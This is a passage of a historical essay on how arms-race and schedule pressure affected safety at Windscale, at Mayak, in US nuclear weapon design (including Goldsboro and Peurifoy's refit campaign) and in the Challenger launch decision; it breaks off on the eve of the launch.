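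Britain was too late to come first in this race. Its leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb to deter the Soviet Union, to remain a great power, and to win back the nuclear cooperation that the US Congress had ended in 1946. Prime Minister Winston Churchill announced the project in March 1955 and gave the scientists a tight schedule. The deadline came from an effort to restrain the arms race, because a ban on nuclear tests might take effect before Britain had proved its bomb. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, by mid-December 1955 it seemed quite possible that Britain would have very little time to test large weapons.

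### How an air-cooled pile works

When a uranium atom splits, it releases fast neutrons. Graphite slows these down, which makes them more likely to split other uranium atoms and keep the chain reaction going. Some of the uranium absorbs neutrons without splitting and turns into plutonium.

Each Windscale pile was a stack of about 2,000 tons of graphite with 3,440 horizontal fuel channels. Workers loaded each channel with 21 cartridges, each a uranium rod about 30 centimeters long sealed in an aluminum can. Air flowed through the channels, took heat from fins on the cans, and left through a chimney more than 400 feet tall. To unload a channel, workers pushed in new cartridges at the front until the old ones fell out at the back into water. The cans were an important safety barrier because they kept the uranium, which burns in air when hot, away from the constant flow of cooling air.

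American plutonium reactors were cooled with water instead of air. Water absorbs neutrons, so a reactor that lost its water would lose its cooling while its chain reaction sped up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, required these reactors to be at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people, and built a 30-mile highway for evacuating the area. Similar rules would have ruled out every site in England and Wales. Christopher Hinton, who ran construction of the British plants, estimated that air cooling would cut costs by 40% and take less time. Britain therefore had a safety reason for choosing air, as well as a wish to build quickly. Groves's rules also show that a program in a wartime race could take expensive precautions, at least in a country with plenty of money and empty land.

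Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. If the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms slip back and release this "Wigner energy" as heat, which can trigger further releases nearby. The American physicist Edward Teller warned British scientists in 1948 that a release might set fire to a fuel rod. William Marley, a physicist at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research center, had also warned that Wigner energy could make a fire worse. Their colleagues thought the risk was slight compared with the dangers of water cooling.

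In 1952 both piles unexpectedly heated up while they were shut down. Closing them for good would have left Britain without plutonium and delayed its weapons by up to four years. The operators instead decided to deliberately release the energy stored in the graphite, a process called annealing. They shut the pile down, turned off the fans, and restarted the chain reaction at low power to warm the graphite. Once the stored energy began to escape, its heat was supposed to spread the release through the rest of the graphite. The operators then shut the pile down again and cooled it.

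The first anneal took place in January 1953. Scientists from Harwell attended the first two or three, then left the job to the operators. The link to the weapons program is strong here, because the need for plutonium was the main reason to keep running two reactors with a newly discovered fault. Annealing was still a reasonable response, provided the operators could see what was happening inside the pile.

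### More material from the same reactors

One well-known change came before the hydrogen bomb project. In 1950 Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told Hinton that the first pile would need more uranium than planned to sustain a chain reaction. Because the aluminum cooling fins absorbed neutrons, a team led by Tom Tuohy, later Windscale's deputy general manager, trimmed a sixteenth of an inch from about a million of them. Smaller fins remove less heat. Lowry (2017), citing the historian Lorna Arnold, reports that the team trimmed the fins on site because of the pressing timetable. That timetable was for Britain's first atomic bomb, tested in October 1952.

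The hydrogen bomb project brought a more dangerous change. Its designers wanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and Churchill's schedule left no time to build a reactor to make it. Windscale's operators put rods of lithium and magnesium into the existing piles, where neutrons turned some of the lithium into tritium. Both metals burn easily, and staff objected to the fire risk, but their superiors dismissed the objections.

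The early tritium cartridges held rods half an inch wide. The next design had a rod 0.65 inches wide in an aluminum can, surrounded by a layer of lead and a second can. Engineers feared the lead might melt. In December 1956 they switched to a rod an inch wide in a single can. The new cartridge held more than twice as much metal per inch of length as the previous design. The switch removed the danger from the lead, but it also removed the outer can and put more flammable metal behind each remaining barrier.

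The new cartridges absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed, as did the bismuth cartridges that Windscale used to make polonium for the devices that start a nuclear explosion. From 1953, the operators compensated by adding slightly enriched uranium to the fuel. According to later accounts, the piles ran hotter because of the drive for tritium, and hot spots developed where there were no thermometers.

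*BBC documentary reveals government reckless in drive for nuclear weapons* (Johnson, 2008) describes a television investigation that blamed government pressure for a flagrant abandonment of safety measures. The broader claim that Britain's hydrogen bomb test program drove tritium production is well supported. However, the dates contradict a common version of the story, in which the first test failed, the government demanded five times as much tritium, and Windscale responded with larger cartridges and smaller fins. The first test was in May 1957, five months after the larger cartridges entered use and almost seven years after Tuohy's team trimmed the fins. Britain exploded Orange Herald, the bomb that was meant to use tritium, about two weeks after the first test, far too soon to have been a response to it. The tritium seems to have added little or nothing to Orange Herald's power.

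The piles also ran for longer between anneals. Operators originally annealed a pile each time it produced a set amount of energy, but this amount was later doubled in two steps. Fewer anneals meant fewer shutdowns and more time making bomb materials, though this doesn't prove production was the motive. Meanwhile, the stored energy was becoming harder to release and required higher temperatures.

J. L. Phillips, an assistant manager, asked Hinton's headquarters for enough thermocouples, or electrical thermometers, to give the control room complete temperature readings during an anneal. Headquarters could supply only 20 for the uranium and 66 for the graphite, or about one graphite thermocouple for every 52 fuel channels. The shortage began because engineers had designed the piles before they knew the piles would need annealing. But by 1957, Windscale had been annealing for more than four years,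 and managers had known of the shortage for much of that time.

The operators also had no proper manual, though writing one would hardly have delayed the bomb. David Mosey, who worked on nuclear safety in Canada for 30 years, found that their only formal written guidance was a memo of less than a hundred words, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

### The filters that stayed

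Windscale did keep one expensive precaution, the filters on its chimneys. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at Harwell, calculated what would happen if fuel caught fire and the air carried radioactive dust up the chimney. When he suggested filters, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second, and the minutes did not record Price's objection.

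Price took his concerns to his superior at Harwell, and they reached Cockcroft. On a visit to the United States, Cockcroft learned that uranium particles had turned up around a similar reactor at Oak Ridge, and he ordered filters for Windscale. The first chimney was already 70 feet high, so builders had to put the filters at the top. Workers and engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". The Oak Ridge particles later proved to have come from a chemical plant, so Cockcroft had ordered a useful precaution partly because of a mistake.

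The extra fan power for the filters cost about £3,000 a week. After the piles had run for some time without an accident, Hinton proposed removing the filters. Windscale's general manager, Gethin Davey, objected, and the Works Committee supported him. Price's objection had succeeded only because someone senior took it up. This time a manager opposed Hinton and won, even though the site was under pressure to produce.

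In 1955 surveyors found radioactive particles around the site. The particles came from cartridges that had missed the water and landed in an air duct, and some faulty filters had let them through. The staff repaired the filters and began installing a better type in the summer of 1957.

### Four days in October

On 7 October 1957 the operators shut down Pile No. 1 for its ninth anneal. Some parts of the graphite had not released their energy in the previous anneal and had been storing it for longer than the rest. The operators restarted the chain reaction that evening and stopped it early the next morning, when two thermocouples had reached 250°C. By 9 a.m. most instruments showed falling temperatures, and the physicist on duty decided that the pile needed a second heating, which began at 11 a.m.

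Operators had used a second heating before, but with more caution. In 1954 and 1955 they waited 24 hours, until every thermocouple showed a falling temperature. In 1956 they went ahead when all but one did. In 1957 they waited about seven hours and reheated the pile when most did. This looks like normalization of deviance, since each success made a weaker check seem sufficient. The pile made no bomb material during an anneal, so the operators had some reason to hurry, but there is no direct evidence that a production deadline influenced the decision.

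Over the next two days one channel kept getting hotter. The operators let in air to cool it, and on 10 October instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity, a sign that a cartridge had burst. The staff knew from earlier anneals that the equipment for locating burst cartridges did not work at such high temperatures, so the operators turned on the fans to cool the pile enough for the equipment to work. By then fuel was probably burning, and the fans fed the fire. At about 4:30 p.m. workers opened an inspection plug and saw glowing metal.

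About 120 channels were on fire. Men in protective suits pushed cartridges out with steel rods and scaffolding poles, and cleared the surrounding channels to make a firebreak. Carbon dioxide had no effect. On the morning of 11 October, Tuohy had the crew pump water into the pile, despite the danger of a hydrogen explosion. The water did little until he also shut off the fans, when the flames died down. The crew kept the water running until the following afternoon.

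### What escaped, and whom it harmed

The filters caught most of the radioactive material from the burning fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *UKAEA works on Windscale* (2007), but some escaped and drifted across Britain and Europe. Estimates of the iodine-131 released include 600 and 740 terabecquerels, and later work suggests the contamination may have been greater. The Chernobyl reactor released more than 2,000 times the larger amount in 1986. Iodine collects in the thyroid, especially in children who drink contaminated milk. Officials did not evacuate anyone, but they banned milk from an area that grew to about 500 square kilometers and had it poured away for about a month.

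The usual estimate is that the fire caused about 100 fatal cancers and 90 non-fatal ones. Researchers calculated these figures from estimated doses and the known risks of radiation rather than by counting patients. A 2024 study found no increase in thyroid cancer linked to the fire among people who had lived in the surrounding county as children. The milk ban may have worked, or the original estimates may have been too high. A 2010 study of workers who helped with the cleanup found no significant long-term effects either.

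These results do not rule out most of the predicted deaths. Only about 10 of the 100 were from thyroid cancer, while polonium accounted for about 70, mostly from lung cancer. Seventy extra deaths over several decades in a large population would be almost impossible to detect. If the estimate is right, most of the deaths came from a material that was in the pile only because bomb designers needed it.

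### The Penney inquiry

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed an inquiry under William Penney, the scientist in charge of Britain's bomb program. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, lists the other members as Harwell's deputy director and two of the Authority's own engineering consultants. The panel interviewed 37 people and finished in ten days.

Penney's committee concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied "too soon and too rapidly". It praised their response to the fire but strongly criticized the technical and organizational weaknesses at Windscale. It thought the heating had most likely burst one or more uranium cans, but it could not rule out a burst lithium-magnesium cartridge.

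If a tritium cartridge started the fire, the hurried hydrogen bomb program supplied the first material to burn. If a burst uranium can started it, the same accident could have happened in a pile that made only plutonium, although the tritium cartridges may still have made the fire worse. Penney was not a neutral judge, because he was the customer for Windscale's products. But Arnold, who studied the official papers three decades later, also concluded that the precise cause was unclear.

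Arnold, the Authority's official historian, rejected the blame that fell on the operators. She argued that they had faced "an accident which had become inevitable". This is a little too strong, because waiting longer before the second heating might have prevented the fire on that occasion. But she was right that the operators had too few instruments and too little guidance to judge the risk well, and that people above them were responsible for both.

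The Authority wanted to publish Penney's report in full. Harold Macmillan, prime minister since January 1957, refused, although he admired its "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness". According to Nuclear Engineering International, he thought the report would badly shake public confidence in the nuclear program, and he feared its effect on a new agreement with the United States. Britain was close to regaining American nuclear cooperation, which resumed in 1958, and evidence of carelessness could have turned Congress against it. IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* also connects the period with delicate negotiations between the two governments.

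On 8 November Macmillan told Parliament that the fire had happened during "a routine maintenance operation" (Hansard, 1957). Anneals were necessary and fairly regular, but each one behaved differently, so "routine" was misleading. The government published a less technical account that blamed poor instruments and errors of judgment by the staff. When one member of Parliament asked for an independent inquiry into any future accident, Macmillan replied that the real experts all worked for the Authority in one way or another.

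The full report stayed secret until 1988. Macmillan withheld it even from Hinton, who had built the piles and now ran the electricity industry, which was about to operate its own reactors. In this case, the wish for American cooperation directly weakened safety practice by keeping the most detailed account of the accident from someone who could have used it.

The fire still led Britain to create an independent nuclear inspectorate, later headed by Ronald Gausden, who had managed the piles during the fire. According to Hansard (1958), a technical committee recommended annealing Pile No. 2 and returning it to normal use, but only after engineers had installed better instruments and made other changes. The Authority never restarted it. Losing the first pile did not stop the hydrogen bomb tests. Britain exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, the day of Macmillan's statement.

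BEPO, a smaller air-cooled graphite reactor at Harwell, provides a rough comparison. It had no bomb quota and ran until 1968 without a similar fire. But it produced only about a thirtieth as much power as a Windscale pile, so it would have been easier to operate safely in any case.

### Mayak

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals. Soviet leaders were trying to match the American atomic bomb as quickly as possible. Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

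Of all the hazards at Mayak, the salvage of the reactor's fuel has the clearest connection to the race. Early in 1949 corrosion damaged the reactor's fuel channels. The Soviet Union had too little uranium for a second load, so workers removed tens of thousands of radioactive fuel slugs, sorted them and put the usable ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, joined in the sorting and received a large dose of radiation. Waiting for new fuel would have exposed fewer people but delayed the bomb.

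In the worst early years, average doses at the reactor and the chemical plant reached about one sievert a year, some fifty times the usual modern limit for radiation workers. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in well over a thousand people. Later studies found more lung, liver and bone cancer among workers who had absorbed more plutonium. Mayak's managers knew that the doses exceeded their own limits, so the harm was only partly due to ignorance.

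The chemical plant, which separated plutonium from used fuel, also produced radioactive liquid. From 1949 to 1956 Mayak discharged about 76 million cubic meters of waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking, washing and watering cattle. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951. The discharges probably began because of the rush for plutonium, since building enough storage tanks first would have taken time. But officials also failed to warn the villagers or give them clean wells, and the rush does not explain this because neither step would have delayed the bomb. The authorities moved several thousand people, some of them years after the worst discharges. Long-term studies of about 30,000 people who lived along the river have found that leukemia and other cancers were more common among those who received higher doses.

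On 29 September 1957, eleven days before workers discovered the fire at Windscale, a waste tank at Mayak exploded. The waste generated heat and needed constant cooling. The cooling system had failed, and the staff had neither repaired it nor reliably monitored the temperature. The liquid evaporated, and the remaining salts exploded with the force of tens of tons of TNT. The radioactive cloud contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometers long. According to IOP Publishing, the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people, and the Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989.

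When the tank at Mayak exploded, the Soviet Union had already had an atomic bomb for eight years and had tested a hydrogen bomb. The arms race had created the waste and still encouraged Mayak to put production first, but repairing the tank's cooling would have cost the program very little. Neglect explains the explosion better than any deadline does, and secrecy helped the neglect continue because nobody outside Mayak could demand repairs.

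## Did the arms race delay safer nuclear weapons?

The plutonium and tritium from these plants went into weapons that could also have accidents. American policymakers set two requirements for the weapons, known as "always/never". According to Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers their non-nuclear parts, a weapon had to always work when the country chose to use it, and never detonate because of an accident, fault, mistake or malice.

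A nuclear bomb must detonate when ordered and must not detonate by accident, and these demands conflict. Suppose a single switch separates a bomb's battery from its detonators. It has a 1% chance of failing to close when ordered and a 1% chance of closing by itself in a crash. If engineers add a second switch in series, and the two fail independently, the chance that a crash closes both falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a dud rises to about 2%. If they add the second switch in parallel instead, the chance of a dud falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a crash connects the battery to the detonators rises to about 2%.

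Until the late 1950s, most American bombs had a simpler protection. Their uranium or plutonium came in a separate capsule, and without it no accident could cause a nuclear explosion. Later "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear material built in, so bombers could stand ready with complete weapons on board. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". But a Sandia study the next year called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because the military wanted its weapons so ready for use, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

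Sealed-pit weapons made one-point safety essential. A bomb's nuclear core is surrounded by conventional explosive, which detonators set off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. A bullet or a fire would probably set off the explosive at only one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation produces almost no nuclear yield. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) gives the limit as the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, compared with about 30 million pounds for the Hiroshima bomb. The standard the Pentagon adopted in 1968 allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a one-point detonation will exceed four pounds.

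### The emergency bombs of 1954

The first American hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile before engineers had finished developing them. In May 1952, Sandia and Los Alamos proposed an "emergency capability" weapon called the TX-14. According to *History of the Early Thermonuclear Weapons* (1967), a declassified Sandia history, engineers would skip the tests of whether the bomb suited operational use, nobody would know how reliable it was, and trained scientists would have to help assemble it. It would also lack an in-flight insertion device, which kept the nuclear capsule apart from the rest of the bomb until the aircraft was airborne, so a crash on takeoff would have involved a complete weapon.

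Planners feared that if the Soviet Union was first to produce a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, the American lead would shrink and Soviet policy might change. According to the Sandia history, this alone justified "considerable technical risk". The TX-14 entered the stockpile in February 1954, six months after the Soviet Union announced its first thermonuclear test.

A second emergency design, the TX-17/24, followed in May. Engineers did not begin drop tests of its parachute, which would give the bomber more time to escape the blast, until November. A version with an in-flight insertion mechanism "for increased safety" arrived in March 1955, and by September technicians had converted all the earlier bombs of that type. They had already retired the TX-14.

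This is unusually direct evidence that a race weakened safety practice, because the plans from 1952 listed the missing steps and the history gives the rivalry as the justification. But the added risk was short-lived, because the laboratories supplied the missing mechanism within about a year. The stockpile held few of these bombs, and no known accident involved them.

### A safety device that disabled the warhead

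After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US Navy brought forward its first Polaris missile submarine by about three years, to 1960. The Livermore laboratory in California designed the missile's warhead, the W47. Its designers doubted that it was one-point safe, but they could not test a new core after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in November 1958, and the Navy did not want to wait.

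Livermore instead put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core to prevent a chain reaction. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead armed. The first submarine went on patrol with these warheads in November 1960.

In storage, some of the wires became brittle, so they could break or stick instead of coming out. According to some later accounts, more than half of the warheads might have been duds by the mid-1960s. Testing had resumed in September 1961, and Livermore eventually replaced the core with one that was one-point safe without a wire.

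Race pressure explains why the Navy deployed the W47 before the laboratory could redesign it. But the designers did add a safety device, and the damage was mainly to the weapon's reliability. The test moratorium, which was meant to restrain the race, also hindered a redesign because it ruled out the full tests that a new core required. Los Alamos still secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields during the moratorium to check whether other weapons were one-point safe.

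Weapon designers later cited such faults to argue against a permanent test ban. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) link the stockpile's history of problems to the need for more nuclear tests. They worked at Livermore, which had an interest in continued testing. The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, argues in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the simplest ways to reduce the remaining danger were to handle weapons differently and keep fewer of them. Better electrical safety, which Sandia's dissenters pushed for in the 1970s, did not depend on nuclear tests.

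### Two bombs over North Carolina

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. The plane had been on airborne alert, flying armed so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy it on the ground. Three of its eight crew members died.

As the aircraft broke up, cords pulled the safety pins out of one bomb, as they would in a real attack. Its generator started, its pressure switches began to operate and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground, "it tried to fire", according to a Sandia account quoted in Restricted Data's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013). An arming switch that the crew had left on "safe" blocked the firing signal. One-point safety would not have helped, because a proper firing signal sets off all the detonators together.

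The second bomb fell without a working parachute. The impact turned its arming switch to the "armed" position but also broke the contacts inside, and its high-voltage battery never started. The National Security Archive concludes that this bomb was not close to exploding. But the accident showed that a crash could move the same kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding.

In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised a weapon safety group at Sandia, wrote that one "dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser found the memo while researching a book, according to KVPR (2013). Jones also judged that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

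A safety switch prevented the Goldsboro bomb from exploding, so the bomb arguably worked as designed. But Sandia staff knew of about 30 other cases in which people or faults had operated this type of switch by accident. Nobody can calculate the odds of an explosion at Goldsboro from that number without knowing how many switches were in use and for how long.

The Air Force was already removing the cords from such bombs when the accident happened. Its bomber commander, General Thomas Power, had proposed removing the cords in 1959, though he wanted to balance safety against reliability and a quick response. Airborne alert continued for another seven years, until after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In both crashes, conventional explosive in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

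The crew of the bomber in Greenland had been monitoring an early-warning radar station at Thule so that they could tell headquarters if an attack had disabled it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose history of these flights the National Security Archive cites, has pointed out that a crash into the station could have looked like an attack. The flight could therefore have caused a false alarm, which it was meant to help prevent.

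### Peurifoy's campaign

In 1968 Sandia set up a group to study what fires and crashes did to a weapon's electrical system. The group found that burned circuit boards could conduct electricity instead of insulating, and that melted solder could reconnect broken circuits. Either could let current bypass a safety switch.

By 1972 the group had a better design, which surrounded the parts that fire the bomb with an electrical barrier. The only way through was a "strong link", a switch that closed only in response to a signal pattern that an accident was very unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier was a "weak link", a part essential for firing. In a serious fire it would fail before the strong link did, so the bomb should become a dud.

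New weapons could be built with this system, but thousands of older ones lacked it. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and concluded by the end of the year that older bombs on alert needed a refit. He said that nobody could still assume they wouldn't explode in an accident.

The first resistance came from inside Sandia. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a briefing for Sandia's senior managers on 1 February 1974. Vice presidents Tom Cook and Al Narath led the opposition to refitting the old weapons. They argued successfully that a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research.

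Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, supported him. On 15 November 1974 Fowler sent a formal letter to General Ernest Graves, who ran the government's nuclear weapons program. He proposed refitting or retiring seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four more. Until then, he wrote, the secretary of defense should know the risks, and the military should keep these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

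Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, visited Sandia and saw the burned hardware. Stevens reports that both reacted angrily. Because of the letter, Cotter's office soon required a less sensitive explosive in the B77, the only new bomb then in development. But for the older weapons, the main response was more studies.

A joint review in 1975 and 1976 found that, for every weapon, nobody could predict the chance of a nuclear explosion in some accidents. Senior officials decided they could keep studying the problem and improve the stockpile gradually because no such explosion had ever happened. Sandia's experts disagreed and said four weapons, including the B28 and B53 bombs, needed attention on a "time urgent" basis.

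Livermore also objected to the cost of Sandia's safety system, complaining that it was pricing new weapons "out of the market." It blamed the system for the high cost of the B77, which the government canceled in December 1977. Later reviews attributed that cost to the many other new technologies in the bomb.

In March 1979 the Pentagon accepted the goal of a safer stockpile but preferred to reach it by replacing weapons. It would allow refits only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to exclude 17. The Air Force did not finish fitting better devices to the B28s and B53s on alert until 1988, and even those fell short of the modern standard.

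By then Peurifoy's main concern was the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with these missiles burned for hours on the ground in North Dakota, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the missiles. In February 1988 Peurifoy, now a vice president, invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to Sandia to hear about the danger of older weapons, but nobody replied. That summer a review panel under Gordon Moe warned that the chance of an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until officials dealt with the problems. In early 1989 Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, softened the wording of another letter and sent it to a lower-ranking official, but he got no reply either.

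The breakthrough came partly by luck. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Moe soon briefed Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's immediate superior refused to approve the trip. Narath, by then Sandia's president, wanted him at a staff meeting that day but eventually let him attend the briefing.

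After a leak to the press, Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert bombers in June 1990. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), the effort took twelve years, briefings to more than 5,000 people, two scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé. Counting from Fowler's letter, it took nearly sixteen years.

Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists to investigate. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) largely agreed with Peurifoy. They found that only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical system, 18 years after engineers developed it, and they were most concerned about the SRAM-A.

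Stevens is a partisan source. He worked with Peurifoy for years, later advised him as a consultant, and admits that others might tell the story differently. But the Drell panel supports his technical argument, and the dates and decisions in his account show how slowly officials acted. Peurifoy could brief almost anyone, but for years nobody had to give him a decision. He kept his job and rose to vice president, so retaliation does not explain the delay.

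### Objections that worked

Other objectors in the same weapons program got results much sooner. The groups that reviewed each weapon system's safety had to include minority opinions in their reports. Stevens counts about 50 between 1960 and 1975, more than 90% of them from the only civilian voting member.

In 1970 Richard Shay, a civilian, and two military colleagues warned that a knowledgeable sailor could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy proposed some quick fixes, and his colleagues withdrew their objection, but Shay did not. He arranged a demonstration of how easily a person could cut through the shields, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. In 1974 Shay received a pay raise, partly for this work.

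In 1972 the Army's own safety committee rejected the electrical design of the Safeguard missile defense system, which was meant to shoot down Soviet warheads. The project office challenged the finding because it threatened the schedule. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who had set the 1968 standard, ordered a special assessment about a year and a half before deployment. Engineers found that a single electrical fault could launch a Sprint interceptor, and they corrected the problem. New rules also kept the nuclear warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo.

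Safeguard was a direct product of the arms race and had a deadline, yet an objection to it still received a serious answer. Shay and the Army's committee had the advantage of a formal review whose findings officials had to deal with. Peurifoy, by contrast, was asking the military to spend money on weapons it had already approved.

### Rivalry, money and a clean record

Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains much of the danger. The military kept complete weapons on alert because it feared a surprise attack, which made them much more likely to be in a plane crash than if they had been stored in guarded bunkers. Richard Brodie, who reviewed the safety program for Sandia in 1987, concluded that because of the perceived need to keep weapons on alert, the United States could not claim that it took every possible step to make its weapons safe.

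But fear of being attacked is different from the race pressure that produced the emergency bombs. The Air Force kept B-52s on alert over the following decades mostly out of fear of attack, and it could have carried safer bombs on the same flights.

The race contributed to the slow refits by making new weapons a higher priority, as the Pentagon's 1979 conditions show. Stevens writes that Sandia's staff treated delivery dates for new weapons as absolute requirements and that, to his knowledge, Sandia never missed one. The laboratories and the military services also had their own reasons to prefer new weapons, which brought in money and interesting work, so the Soviet threat was probably only part of the explanation.

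Stevens records objections inside Sandia in 1974 about the lab's reputation and research budget, but none about the Soviet Union. The arms race is also hard to blame for the unanswered letters of 1988 and 1989, because US-Soviet relations were improving by then.

Officials said openly that they could put off the refits because no accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion, and this confidence probably delayed the refits more than the arms race did. This is close to normalization of deviance, since they knew about the fault and grew used to it. Their safety record included the Goldsboro accident, which they could have treated as a warning.

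In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off alert. This removed much of the danger without refitting any weapons. Fowler had asked for a more limited version of the same step in his 1974 letter, and the rivalry was probably the main obstacle to it.

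## Do the same failures occur without a strategic rival, and can a racing program avoid them?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The United States was not racing the Soviet Union to any goal that depended on this flight, but NASA was under heavy schedule pressure, mostly because of promises it had made itself.

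### The shuttle's flight rate

NASA won support for the shuttle in the early 1970s by telling Congress that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and largely pay for itself by carrying satellites for customers, so more flights meant more income. An early plan called for a flight every week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, a total that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it could not have achieved.

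The shuttle program was under strain before the Challenger accident. NASA had received only about two-thirds of the spare parts it needed, so technicians took 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles. Some contract staff worked at least 72 hours a week. Three weeks before the accident, tired workers contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle, less than five minutes before its planned liftoff. Reviewers cleared Challenger to fly while that shuttle was still in orbit on its delayed mission, so they could not consider the damage to that shuttle's boosters.

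The position of the planets also created a deadline. NASA planned to launch two probes toward Jupiter in May 1986, each on a Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile fuel carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. If NASA missed the date, it would have to wait a year. Managers approved several safety waivers and left out improvements planned for a later military version. After Challenger, NASA set aside more than $75 million to improve the two stages, including the safety work it had skipped.

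NASA did have a commercial rival in Europe's Ariane rocket, which was competing for satellite customers. But the Commission attributed the "relentless pressure" to fly more often to the country's reliance on the shuttle, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. After the accident, the government took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which removed much of this pressure without an agreement with any rival.

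### How burned seals became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. A 1977 test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could leave the backup useless. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. The Presidential Commission found no reply to two memos that a Marshall branch chief sent his superior. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not think the problem was serious.

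The designers had assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. NASA and Thiokol kept flying the shuttle and did not redesign the joint. Thiokol later calculated that the deepest possible burn was 0.090 inches, and found in a laboratory test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA used this margin of about 5% to justify more flights.

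In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. The shuttle's rules required a backup, and NASA headquarters waived that requirement less than a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials indicated that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

The damage became more common in 1984, after NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged O-ring in a joint between segments, but more than half of the flights after the change did. The stronger test probably made the hazard worse by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, even though nobody had cut the test to save time.

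In July 1985, after gas damaged a backup ring in another type of joint, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until the problem was under control. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. That December, Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the problem as closed, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked a Thiokol engineer why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records showed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, which Mulloy said was an error.

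### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected temperatures at the launch site to fall into the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C). Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering,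 to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers decided among themselves to recommend launching.

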